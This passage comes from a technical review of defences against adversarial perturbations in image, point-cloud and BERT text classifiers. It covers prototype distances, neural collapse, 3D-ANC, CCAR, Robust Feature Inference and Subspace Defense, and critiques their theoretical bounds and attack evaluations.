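In the first two rows, the attack uses the cosines without the factor of 15, so the probabilities hardly differ between classes. The loss gradient weights each class difference by the probability of the wrong class, and it therefore points towards all the wrong classes at once. Suppose the true class has a cosine of 0.5, the nearest rival 0.4 and the eight others 0. The nearest rival gets only 16% of the weight without the factor, but 98% with it, and the attack then concentrates on the boundary it can reach. PGD has a similar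 problem with saturation, where the logits are too far apart rather than too close together.

Against the better attack, the gain is 0.9 points at 500 steps. Other tests in the paper also point to a small effect. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the embedding raised accuracy under PGD-500 from 54.84% to 60.75%, but accuracy under FAB, a boundary-seeking attack, went from 53.58% to 53.50%. The embedded network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.16%, with no matching baseline. On ImageNet, the reported gains of about seven to eight points were measured only with PGD, and I expect they would shrink under a better attack too.

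 *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) builds on the method with two further penalties on the angles.

### Distance to learned prototypes

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* returns to classification by distance, but with class prototypes that the network learns. Its method, hybrid prototype mixing, freezes the feature map of an adversarially trained network. The prototype for each class mixes a running average of the features of that class over the training data with the average features of the images in the current batch that the original output layer assigns to the class. The logits are the negative distances from an image's features to these prototypes.

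The theoretical case is that distances usually have lower relative sensitivity than dot products, meaning the change in a score divided by the score itself. This doesn't show that the decision is harder to change. In the three-class example, take the features (0.8, 0.3, 5), where the third feature is zero in every centre. A change of length 0.54 brings them to a tie between classes 1 and 2. This change reduces the dot product with the first centre by 59% but increases the distance to that centre by only 1.3%. The distance rule is far less sensitive by this measure, yet both rules reach the tie at the same point, as the algebra above guarantees for fixed prototypes.

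The measured gains are larger than those of hypersphere embedding under the better of the attacks used to test it. The robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model rose from 74.1% to 76.4% at 8/255, while its clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Three other CIFAR-10 models gained between 1.6 and 5.6 points of robust accuracy, three CIFAR-100 models between 0.4 and 1.8, and four ImageNet models between 1.5 and 2.7.

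The step that assigns batch images to classes is discontinuous, which could mask gradients. The gradient-based attacks therefore ran on two smoother substitutes (the original output layer and a version with soft assignments), and the resulting images were then tested on the real model. The Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, ran directly on the real model. The reported accuracy is the lowest under any of these attacks.

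The CIFAR tests were limited, using a quarter of the test images and 40 attack steps instead of AutoAttack's usual 100. Perturbations made on a substitute model may miss weaknesses of the real one, particularly since an image's prototypes depend on the other images in its batch. The MeanSparse add-on's apparent gain disappeared under an attack suited to it. A comparable test here would hold the rest of the batch fixed and push the features towards each wrong class's prototype in turn, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the fixed centres.

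## Class-specific directions and subspaces in feature space

Ordinary training often moves a network towards the same arrangement that fixed centres impose. Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It develops on datasets with equally many images per class, when training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly.

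Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, list four parts of it. Let μ_k be the mean feature vector of class k and μ_G the mean over all classes. As training continues:

- The features of every training image in class k approach μ_k.
- The vectors μ_k − μ_G approach equal lengths and equal angles, so they form a simplex equiangular tight frame.
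- Each output weight row w_k turns towards the direction of μ_k − μ_G.
- The network's choice becomes the class whose mean is nearest to the features.

With ten classes, the angle between any two of these vectors is 96.4 degrees. The simplex spans only the K − 1 feature directions that determine the class, so in a fully collapsed network the features of the training images no longer differ within the null space of W. *Guiding Neural Collapse* (Markou, Ajanthan and Gould, 2024) uses this structure to speed up training by setting W at each step to the simplex nearest to the current class means.

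Su and colleagues note that ordinary networks undergo neural collapse and still have almost no accuracy under adversarial attack. They say the 2020 paper claimed that collapse helps against such attacks. The arrangement that collapse produces looks ideal for robustness because, like the best fixed centres, the vertices are as far apart as vectors of their length can be. With ten classes and vertices of length ρ, any two are 1.49ρ apart.

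### What PGD does to the simplex

Su and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG network (an older convolutional design) on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes through the data. They attacked the training images with ten PGD steps at 8/255. For comparison, they instead added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, which has about the same l2 length as the largest possible PGD perturbation. The noise hardly changed the simplex. Under PGD, the features of images with the same true label no longer gathered at a point, and the class means no longer formed a simplex.

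Much of the structure reappeared when the researchers grouped the perturbed images by predicted label instead. Images the network mistook for class k had mean features in nearly the same direction as μ_k − μ_G, deviating by about 11 degrees, compared with the 96 degrees between classes. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. The lengths of the new class means varied, so the perturbed features landed near the right directions but not exactly on the vertices.

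A second attack pushed the images in each class towards the next class in a fixed cycle, and succeeded on every image. The perturbed class means again had nearly equal angles between them and lined up with the rows of W, although their lengths differed and the features within each class remained spread out.

An untargeted attack only tries to raise the loss for the true class, but it can still carry the features close to another vertex. This may be because the loss gradient weights each class difference by the probability of the wrong class. Once one wrong class gains a lead, it dominates the gradient, and the remaining steps keep pushing the features in its direction.

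A CIFAR-10 perturbation at 8/255 has an l2 length of at most 1.74. If it moves the features from one vertex to another, a distance of 1.49ρ, they move by at least 0.86ρ per unit of l2 length on average. Noise of the same length barely moved them. Neural collapse fixes where the features of clean training images lie but doesn't limit J between those images. Ideal last-layer geometry on clean data therefore doesn't prevent a small input change from moving the features to another class's vertex.

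### Collapse in adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks also collapse. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the features of clean and perturbed training images formed the same simplex, though the perturbed features were more spread out around each vertex. Perturbations of the permitted size no longer changed the predicted class of training images.

But a network can be robust without this structure. TRADES minimises the cross-entropy on clean images plus a penalty, here multiplied by six, on the difference between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. Both terms approached zero on the training set, but the measures of collapse stayed about ten times further from their ideal values than with ordinary adversarial training, and no simplex formed.

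These results are all for training images. The adversarially trained networks classified every perturbed training image correctly, but their robust accuracy on test images was below 40%, and the features of perturbed test images did not form a simplex. Collapse on the training set is therefore a poor predictor of robustness on new images, even when the training set includes perturbed images.

Su and colleagues also built nearest-centre classifiers from the features inside ordinary networks. The classifiers from early layers still labelled about 40% of the PGD images correctly, while the last layer got almost none right. But the attack targeted the network's final output, and an attack on an early-layer classifier would probably reduce its accuracy much further. The result is more useful as a clue that the perturbations change early features only a little and later layers amplify the change.

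### 3D-ANC: a rotating simplex for point clouds

A point cloud describes an object as a list of points in three-dimensional space, such as a laser scanner produces. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, replace the last layer of a point-cloud network with a simplex and train the features to align with it. Their main loss is

L_dot = (w_t·h − s)² / (2s)

where t is the true class and s is the product of the largest lengths allowed for a weight row and a feature vector. Since neither can exceed its limit, the loss is zero only when both have full length and h points along w_t. Like the squared-distance loss for fixed centres, this gives each class a single target point.

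Two additions deal with the data. The ModelNet40 collection has more than ten times as many chairs as bowls, and some of its classes, such as dressers and night stands, have nearly the same shape. To adapt to the imbalance, training can rotate the whole simplex, which keeps all its angles. To separate similar classes, a second loss starts after the first ten of 60 passes:

L_dir = −cos(h, m_t) + cos(h, m_r)

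Here m_t is the mean feature vector of the true class, m_r is the mean of the nearest other class, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The total loss is L_dot + 5L_dir.

Huang and colleagues tested three networks against nine existing attacks. Five are standard attacks that shift, add or delete points, and the other four are designed to preserve the object's shape. The table gives accuracies on ModelNet40, including those under SI, the shape-preserving attack that most reduced the defended networks' accuracy.

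| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Mean of five attacks, before | Mean of five attacks, after | SI, before | SI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 86.2% | 87.1% | 39.5% | 78.8% | 18.7% | 53.0% |
| DGCNN | 88.9% | 90.9% | 27.2% | 80.9% | 2.5% | 28.4% |
| PCT | 89.6% | 91.0% | 47.5% | 77.3% | 3.6% | 24.6% |

The paper highlights a rise in mean accuracy from 27.2% to 80.9%. Accuracy under the strongest attack is a better estimate of robustness, because an attacker can choose the best attack for each object. Under that attack, DGCNN keeps 28.4% accuracy with the paper's defence and 41.9% with an existing defence that trains on mixtures of two objects.

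The remaining gains may also be overstated, because Huang and colleagues report no attack designed for this defence. The simplex and L_dot, without the rotation or the second loss, account for 88% to 97% of the improvement in the mean. 3D-ANC therefore closely resembles the fixed-centre defence whose accuracy fell below 0.5% under an adaptive attack, and that attack would need little change to work against 3D-ANC.

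The defended system also filters out outlying points before it classifies an object. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter may change points that it then deletes, while one who does can keep the changed points close enough to their neighbours to avoid deletion. On undefended networks, the filter alone raised mean accuracy by four to six percentage points. The tests of individual components don't include a version of the defended system without the filter.

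### Removing the projection onto the nearest other-class neighbour

*Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, a digit's nearest neighbours from other classes came mostly from one class. For a 5, they were mainly 8s. The paper proposes removing the part of each output vector that points towards such a neighbour, so that the network has to rely on what distinguishes the classes.

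For each batch, the method makes PGD images and finds the nearest vector z* from a different class for each image's vector z. (The paper treats z as the features in some places and the logits in others.) After the removal step gives a new vector z̃, the training loss is

L(z̃_adv, y) + βL(z̃, y)

The first term uses the perturbed image and the second uses the clean one. On CIFAR-10, β = 6. The correction applies only during training because finding a neighbour from another class requires the image's label.

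Removing a share λ of the projection onto z* would mean subtracting λ(z·z*/‖z*‖²)z*. The paper's formula is different:

z̃ = z − λ(z·z*/‖z‖²)z

The formula in the paper subtracts a multiple of z itself, so it only changes the vector's length. With z = (4, 2), z* = (2, 2) and λ = 1, removing the projection of z onto z* gives (1, −1), which is perpendicular to z*. The paper's formula gives (1.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as z. If z contains the logits, the order of the classes stays the same.

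The code may implement the intended operation. But the chosen λ is 0.001, so either version changes the vector by at most about a thousandth of its length if its neighbours are of similar length. Accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82% when λ varied from 0.0001 to 0.1. Removing the projection therefore probably causes little of the measured improvement.

The theoretical argument has a related gap, because a smaller Lipschitz constant in the last layer does not by itself imply better robustness. Singh and colleagues show that the rescaling reduces this constant, and infer that robustness improves. But multiplying W by 0.999 also reduces the constant, and it leaves the decision boundary in the same place. The logit gaps and their gradients shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the first-order distance r_k.

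The tests are stronger than those of 3D-ANC, since they include AutoAttack. These are the results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-20 | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.78% | 51.30% | 47.63% | 57.27% | 28.66% | 24.60% |
| TRADES | 82.41% | 52.76% | 49.37% | 57.94% | 29.25% | 24.71% |
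| MART | 80.70% | 54.02% | 47.49% | 55.03% | 30.32% | 25.13% |
| Squeeze training | 83.10% | 54.62% | 50.50% | 58.44% | 30.53% | 25.61% |
| Projection removal | 81.26% | 54.82% | 49.14% | 55.43% | 31.55% | 26.31% |

MART, which gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong, is the most relevant comparison because projection removal builds on it. Projection removal improves on MART's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.18 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it ranks first under PGD-20 but behind TRADES and squeeze training under AutoAttack. The pattern is the same on the larger WideResNet-34-10, where projection removal beats squeeze training under PGD-20 (58.40% to 57.73%) but trails it under AutoAttack (51.33% to 53.54%).

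Singh and colleagues took the baseline results from earlier papers and did not report the spread over repeated runs, so differences of about one percentage point could come from variation between training runs. The 32.34% accuracy they report on CIFAR-100 under 100 PGD steps also looks wrong, because it is higher than the accuracy under 20 steps, and extra steps should make the attack stronger.

The method appeared to separate the classes better in feature space. On attacked CIFAR-100 images, the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them was 0.46 with projection removal and 0.13 without it. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own class than to any other, rose from −0.008 to 0.009. Both silhouette scores are close to zero, so the classes still overlapped heavily.

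### CCAR: a block of features for each class

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, give each class its own block of feature coordinates. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with 100 classes each block has five coordinates, and the 12 left over belong to no class. The training loss is

L = cross-entropy + λ · (1/m) · Σ h_j²

where the sum covers the m coordinates outside the true class's block and λ = 3. With four features and two classes, for example, class 1 might own the first two coordinates. An image of class 1 with features (3, 1, 0.5, 0.1) would then have a penalty of (0.25 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13 before multiplication by λ. The values 3 and 1 cost nothing, so features can still vary freely within the block.

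The hope is that an attacker would have to build up a large signal in another class's block. Samanta and colleagues support this with a corollary that they call certified robustness. If the features of an image of class y lie entirely in its block and every w_k lies in its own block, then no feature change shorter than

τ = min over k ≠ y of (w_y·h) / ‖w_y − w_k‖

can change the prediction. The algebra is correct, but it owes little to the blocks. For any linear last layer without constants b, the exact distance in feature space to the boundary with class k is (w_y − w_k)·h / ‖w_y − w_k‖. The block assumptions make w_k·h zero, and the formula becomes τ.

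The assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. An image of another class y contributes p_k h to the gradient of w_k, and its features h lie in block y. If these features are positive, each training step pushes the entries of w_k in block y below zero. Samanta and colleagues overlook this contribution when they argue that w_k receives no cross-entropy gradient outside its block and that weight decay therefore shrinks those entries to zero. This particular error is safe, because a negative w_k·h puts the boundary further away than τ.

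Features that leak into other blocks can have the opposite effect. If each image's features were perfectly confined to one block, about 99% of them would be zero. The measured share was about 58% on CIFAR-100 and 28% on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, though many of the nonzero values may be small.

Even if both assumptions held, τ would be a distance in feature space. Suppose two classes have one feature each, with w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1), and an image has features (1, 0). Then τ = 1/√2, about 0.707. If the feature map is the identity, the attacker needs an input change of that length. If the map stretches every input change by a factor of 100, a change of 0.00707 is enough, although τ is the same.

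A guarantee for inputs therefore needs a bound on J. If the features change by at most M per unit of input change everywhere, the prediction stays the same within an input distance of τ/M. Certified-radius methods provide such a bound, but CCAR neither computes nor limits M.

The experiments are consistent with this gap. On ImageNet-100, CCAR outperformed ordinary cross-entropy training under Gaussian noise and the fast gradient sign method at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Under 20-step PGD, it only matched the ordinary network, which normally has almost no accuracy at 8/255. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry does not resist iterative attacks.

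The gain under the one-step attack is hard to attribute to robustness, because the attacked networks had trained with 40% of their labels randomised, and CCAR tolerates wrong labels well. At that noise level, a linear classifier on its frozen features reached 80.52% on clean ImageNet-100 images, compared with 76.20% for ordinary training. With 90% noise on CIFAR-100, the figures were 74.21% and 52.74%. An advantage on clean images could easily carry over to weak attacks. Tests on networks trained with correct labels would separate robustness from tolerance of wrong labels.

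### Feature displacement as a diagnostic

These methods all assume that stable, well-separated features accompany robust predictions. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) tested whether feature geometry can be used to tell how robust a network is. They trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 handwritten digits. Three networks trained only on clean images. The other 45 each trained on images perturbed by one of three single-step attacks at one of five perturbation sizes, with three random seeds for each combination.

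The researchers took the 64 features before the last layer for 1,000 test images, clean and perturbed, and placed them together in a three-dimensional map that preserves neighbourhoods. They then computed three measures:

- Displacement is the average distance between an image's clean and perturbed points, divided by the typical distance between two clean images.
- Neighbour recovery is the share of perturbed points that have their own clean version among the ten nearest clean points.
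- Maximum mean discrepancy is a statistical distance between the whole set of clean points and the whole set of perturbed points.

The study's main claim is that the same defences can rank in opposite ways on accuracy and geometry. When each network faced the attack it had trained on, the "l-infinity" network lost the least accuracy. But averaged over all three attacks, it had the largest displacement and the lowest neighbour recovery of the trained defences at the middle perturbation size and above.

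Most of this conflict arises because the attacks differ in strength. The study's l-infinity attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the most sensitive pixel moves by the full ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the same limit but moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by ε, unless clipping at black or white shortens the move. At ε = 8/255, FGSM's perturbations had an average l2 length of 0.67, compared with 0.16 for the study's attack. The undefended networks lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under the study's attack.

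The two rankings match when FGSM is used against every network instead. The table shows results at the largest perturbation size, which is 32/255 for FGSM and the l-infinity attack. Displacement is in thousandths of a map unit before division, and two clean images are typically about 30 apart.

| Training | Accuracy lost, own attack | Accuracy lost, FGSM | Displacement, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | – | 85.6 points | 12.5 |
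| FGSM | 32.6 points | 32.6 points | 6.1 |
| l2 attack | 39.8 points | 41.2 points | 7.5 |
| l-infinity attack | 17.3 points | 72.1 points | 9.5 |

The order is the same at 8/255 and 16/255. At the two smallest sizes, the defended networks differ too little for a ranking to mean much. So displacement tracked robustness fairly well in these networks when all faced the same attack, but it did not measure how much robustness a defence added. Training on the l-infinity attack reduced normalised displacement by 28%, from 0.414 to 0.300, but reduced the accuracy loss by only 16%.

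Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge the limits of small networks and single-step attacks. The limit to single-step attacks matters a great deal because networks trained on FGSM, which is single-step, can resist that attack and still fail under PGD, which is multi-step.

Displacement also counts feature changes that don't affect the classifier's output. With 64 features and ten classes, at least 55 feature dimensions have no effect on the decision. In the three-class example, raising the third pixel by one unit moves the features by ten units without changing any logit, whereas the perturbation that produces a tie moves them by only 0.82. The harmless change would therefore get a much higher displacement score. Projecting the feature changes onto the differences between output weights, and dividing by the margin, would remove this error.

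## Projecting trained output weights onto robust features

The methods above shape the features during training. Editing the output weights of a finished network takes less computation and leaves the feature map unchanged. Projecting these weights onto their own row space changes nothing, so the edit has to remove feature directions that the classifier uses. In *Fast Adaptive Test-Time Defense with Robust Features*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) propose Robust Feature Inference (RFI), which chooses those directions using the statistics of the training features. The journal version is *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh et al., 2024).

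### The algorithm

RFI has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and average hhᵀ over them. This gives a d by d matrix Σ, which the paper calls the covariance, although it does not subtract the mean.
2. Compute the eigenvectors u_i of Σ, which are perpendicular unit directions in feature space, and their eigenvalues λ_i. Each λ_i is the mean squared size of the features along u_i.
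3. For every class c, give each direction the score λ_i(w_c·u_i)².
4. Keep the K₀ directions with the highest scores for each class, and pool the choices of all classes.
5. Replace W with WP, where P is the orthogonal projection onto the pooled directions.

The score is the mean squared contribution of a direction to logit c. By default, K₀ equals the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, the pool therefore contains between 10 and 100 of a ResNet-18's 512 directions, depending on how many the classes share.

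WP has the same shape as W, so a prediction takes as much computation as before. The only extra computation is one pass over the training data and one eigendecomposition. Most test-time defences adjust the input or the network for every prediction. Singh and colleagues compare RFI with Anti-adv, which alters each input and takes eight times as long as the plain network, and SODEF, which adds a layer and takes twice as long. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) still describes existing test-time defences as slow and too weak against strong attacks.

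The edit gives a white-box attacker no difficulty. WP is an ordinary linear layer, and the loss gradient becomes JᵀPWᵀ(p − y).

### An example with one logit

Suppose a classifier has two features and decides by the sign of a single logit, z = h₁ + h₂. The eigenvectors of Σ are the two feature axes, with eigenvalues 4 and 0.1. Both weights are 1, so the scores are also 4 and 0.1. Keeping only the first direction, which has the higher score, changes the weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0) and reduces their length from 1.41 to 1.

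For an image with the fairly typical features (2, 0.3), the edit lowers the logit from 2.3 to 2 but raises the distance to the boundary in feature space from 2.3/1.41 = 1.63 to 2. However, the edit also removes any margin the second feature supplied. For the features (0.2, 0.3), the distance falls from 0.35 to 0.2. For (−0.1, 0.3), the logit falls from 0.2 to −0.1 and the prediction changes.

The effect in pixels depends on J. If the feature map multiplies the first pixel by ten to get h₁ and copies the second to get h₂, the logit's input gradient is (10, 1) before the edit and (10, 0) after it. The first image's distance to the boundary then falls slightly, from 0.23 to 0.2. If the feature map instead copies the first pixel and multiplies the second by ten, the gradient goes from (1, 10) to (1, 0), and the distance rises from 0.23 to 2. If the eigenvalues are the same in both cases, RFI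 gives the same scores, because it scores features by how much they vary on clean images and doesn't measure how easily an attacker can move them.

### What the robustness bound shows

Singh and colleagues justify the scores with a theorem about regression. It assumes that the target for class c equals the trained model's own output plus independent noise, with mean zero and variance at most σ². It also assumes that the feature map has Lipschitz constant L, so an input change of length Δ moves the features by at most LΔ. Robustness here means the expected product of the target y_c and the projected model's output, after an attacker has made that product as small as possible. For a projection onto eigenvectors of Σ, this quantity is at least

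Σ_kept λ_i(w_c·u_i)² − LΔ‖w_c‖ · √(σ² + Σ_all λ_i(w_c·u_i)²)

The first sum covers the kept directions and the second covers all directions. Only the first depends on which directions are kept, so the best K₀ directions to keep are those with the highest scores.

However, every score is zero or positive, so the bound is highest when RFI drops nothing. In the example without noise, the bound is 4.1 − 2.86LΔ with both directions and 4 − 2.86LΔ with one. The theorem can be used to choose which directions to keep if some must be removed, but it doesn't justify removing any.

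A small change to the proof would supply one. The attacker's influence depends on the length of the projected weights Pw_c, so ‖Pw_c‖ can replace ‖w_c‖ in the second term. With one direction, the bound in the example becomes 4 − 2.02LΔ, which is better than the original once LΔ exceeds about 0.12. This matches the intuition behind RFI but introduces a trade-off that the scores don't reflect.

The paper also defines a direction's informativeness as the expected product of target and output on clean data, which exactly equals its robustness score. Singh and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the most robust directions are also the most useful. But it means the ranking contains no information about attacks, so it can't separate useful directions that are fragile from those that are stable.

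The result is even weaker when applied to a softmax classifier, because class labels are not the network's logits plus independent noise, and a high product for one logit does not guarantee that that logit stays above the others. For a deep network, L is also usually so large that the bound would probably be negative at any interesting perturbation size.

RFI scores each weight row separately, but the decision depends on the differences between rows. For example, if two classes have rows (5, 1) and (5, −1) and both eigenvalues are 1, the first direction scores 25 for each class and the second scores 1. If RFI keeps one direction, both rows become (5, 0) and the two logits are always equal. Scoring w_c − w_k would avoid this. The problem may be small in practice, because the cross-entropy updates to the rows sum to zero and so don't build up a shared component.

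Singh and colleagues also connect RFI with early stopping. For a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error with step size η, they show that the weight along u_i reaches a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)ᵗ of its final value after t steps. With η = 0.1, the weights in the example would be about (0.99, 0.10) after ten steps, so stopping there would have nearly the same effect as dropping the second direction.

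Singh and colleagues cite neural collapse to justify setting K₀ to K, the number of classes. But in a fully collapsed network, the training features span at most K directions and the rows of W lie within them. RFI would keep all of these directions, so WP would equal W. Neural collapse can explain why replacing W with WP lowers clean accuracy only slightly, but any gain in robustness has to come from the part of W that has not collapsed.

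### Results under PGD

The main tests use 40-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The network is a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet and a ResNet-18 on the other datasets.

| Data | Base training | Clean, before | Clean, RFI | PGD, before | PGD, RFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.28% | 88.53% | 1.02% | 4.35% |
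| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, on images rebuilt from robust features | 78.69% | 78.75% | 1.30% | 7.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.53% | 83.22% | 42.20% | 43.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with blended images | 91.86% | 91.26% | 44.76% | 46.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, Carlini–Wagner loss | 85.11% | 84.97% | 40.01% | 42.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 55.30% | 55.27% | 20.08% | 20.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 55.17% | 55.11% | 28.25% | 28.56% |
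| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 62.42% | 62.39% | 33.38% | 33.50% |

RFI doesn't make an ordinary network robust. It lowered that network's clean accuracy by almost seven points, and accuracy under attack was still only 4.35%. Adversarially trained networks gained between one and three points of accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and lost little clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain was 12 more images classified correctly out of 10,000.

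Changing the attack settings can shift accuracy by more than some of these gains. When Singh and colleagues reduced PGD's step size, the accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network without RFI rose from 42.20% to 44.44%, a larger change than the 1.09-point gain from RFI. RFI was still ahead by about one point at the new step size.

Applying RFI to the layer before the last reduced accuracy under PGD from 42.20% to 36.06%, which supports applying it to the last layer. In a second control experiment, a network trained with only ten features in its last hidden layer reached 42.43%, compared with 42.73% for 512 features and 43.53% for 512 features with RFI. The small gain from RFI therefore doesn't come simply from having fewer features.

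### Results under AutoAttack

Singh and colleagues also edited models from RobustBench. They ran the components of AutoAttack separately on each edited model, and the last column below gives the lowest resulting accuracy.

| Data | Base model | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, RFI | Lowest single attack, RFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, 500,000 extra images | 59.53% | 60.72% | 60.21% |
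| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 49.25% | 50.75% | 51.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, early stopping | 53.42% | 54.64% | 51.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, 50 million synthetic images | 67.31% | 67.29% | 67.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 31.08% | 31.29% | 31.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 27.67% | 27.80% | 28.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18, early stopping | 18.95% | 19.23% | 18.13% |
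| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10, synthetic images | 38.83% | 39.10% | 39.68% |

Three CIFAR-10 models gained between 1.2 and 1.5 points, and the strongest gained nothing. The CIFAR-100 gains are all below 0.3 points.

Some of these figures can't be right. Accuracy under AutoAttack should never exceed accuracy under one of its components, but it does in three of the eight rows. Different settings could explain a gap of half a point, but not the 3.45 points for the early-stopped CIFAR-10 model. For that model without RFI, Singh and colleagues report 50.12% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD, while Croce and Hein (2020) measured 57.00% in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

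The evidence on ImageNet is more limited. Two adversarially trained models gained between 0.16 and 0.66 percentage points under each of AutoAttack's components. For example, a ResNet-50 went from 34.02% to 34.68% under the PGD component that uses logit ratios. Singh and colleagues didn't run the full AutoAttack because of the compute it requires. They also used a "dynamic" version of RFI, which recomputes the kept directions from batches of test images. They say this version needs a model that stays fixed for the attacker and adapts only for the defender, a condition that would not bind a white-box attacker.

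### Calibration and transferred attacks

The paper's largest gains, between 4 and 9 points on CIFAR-10, appear after calibration. Singh and colleagues calibrate with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant so that the probabilities better match the network's actual accuracy. This can't change a prediction, so it can't change which perturbations are adversarial. Yet the adversarially trained network with RFI scored 43.29% under PGD before calibration and 50.08% after it. Perturbations that fooled the first version should also fool the second, so the attack probably became weaker. (Clean accuracy also changed, by 1.65 points in one case, so the two experiments must have differed in something besides temperature.)

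Croce and Hein had already shown that the scale of the logits can strongly affect PGD. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy under their cross-entropy version of PGD but 40.22% under AutoAttack. Most of the defence's gradient entries were exactly zero until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

Transferred attacks give a useful check, because the base network and its RFI version have the same feature map. Singh and colleagues computed perturbations on each calibrated network and tested them on both, at 8/255:

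| Base training | Base, own attack | Base, RFI's attack | RFI, own attack | RFI, base's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 42.96% | 42.85% | 50.08% | 41.38% |
| Adversarial, with blended images | 46.22% | 47.92% | 51.34% | 43.44% |
| Adversarial, Carlini–Wagner loss | 41.62% | 40.73% | 50.48% | 39.10% |
| TRADES | 53.67% | 55.43% | 58.20% | 52.88% |

A white-box attack on the RFI network should be stronger than one transferred from another network. Instead, the transferred attack lowers accuracy by 5 to 11 points more than the white-box attack does, which is a classic sign of masked gradients. If each network's robustness is measured by the lower of its accuracies under the two attacks, RFI makes all four networks less robust, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Singh and colleagues nevertheless interpret the transfer results as evidence that RFI does not mask gradients.

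One transfer result without calibration suggests the opposite. The early-stopped CIFAR-100 model has 18.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 12.55% on images that AutoAttack made for its RFI version. If both figures are right, the base model can be fooled on at least a third of the images that survived AutoAttack, and RFI adds about seven points of robust accuracy. An error in the experiment seems more likely.

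Singh and colleagues call their attacks adaptive, and most of them do attack the edited weights directly. They also tried averaging gradients over random transformations of the input, and RFI still gained 0.8 to 1.8 points at 8/255, but that technique is meant for defences with random components, which RFI lacks. A better test would start from the base network's perturbations, continue the attack on the edited network with a loss built from logit differences, and count an image as robust only if every attempt failed.

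### Variation between runs and the number of directions

The reported standard deviations come from repeating the calibration five times on the same trained network, so they don't show whether the gains would recur in newly trained networks. The RobustBench results have no error estimates because each model exists as a single set of downloaded weights. The gains have the same sign in almost every test, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a weakness in the attack would also make RFI look consistently better, so the consistency is weak evidence that RFI improves robustness.

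The number of kept directions, K₀, has a modest effect on CIFAR-10 and a relatively large one on CIFAR-100. For the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the best K₀ was 10, where the eigenvalues drop sharply. For the RobustBench models, a grid search found the best values between 15 and 35 on CIFAR-10 and between 100 and 150 on CIFAR-100. Tuning usually added 0.2 to 0.3 points under AutoAttack, and 0.6 in one case. On CIFAR-100, this is about as much as RFI gained before tuning. If the search used the attacked test images, the tuned figures are biased upwards.

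The evidence best supports a gain of between zero and about 1.5 points from applying RFI to an adversarially trained network. Even half a point would be worth having because RFI adds no computation at inference, but the transfer results leave real doubt about whether there is any gain.

### A learned subspace for text classifiers

In *Subspace Defense*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to BERT, a language model that turns a text into a feature vector for a linear classifier. They compared the singular values of clean texts' features, attacked texts' features and the differences between the two. The values fell quickly for the clean features and the differences, but more slowly for the attacked features. Zheng and colleagues inferred that clean signals and perturbations each occupy a few directions and that these overlap little. The evidence is indirect because singular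 values show how many directions matter, but not which ones.

Instead of choosing directions with a formula, they train two linear layers between BERT and the classifier. The first compresses the features h to r numbers, and the second expands them again to a vector ĥ of the original length. An r between 5 and 10 worked best. The training loss has three parts:

- the classification loss on adversarially perturbed word embeddings
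- the squared distance between h and ĥ, which pushes the layers to preserve the features
- a measure of statistical dependence between the kept part ĥ and the discarded part h − ĥ, called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero only if the two are independent

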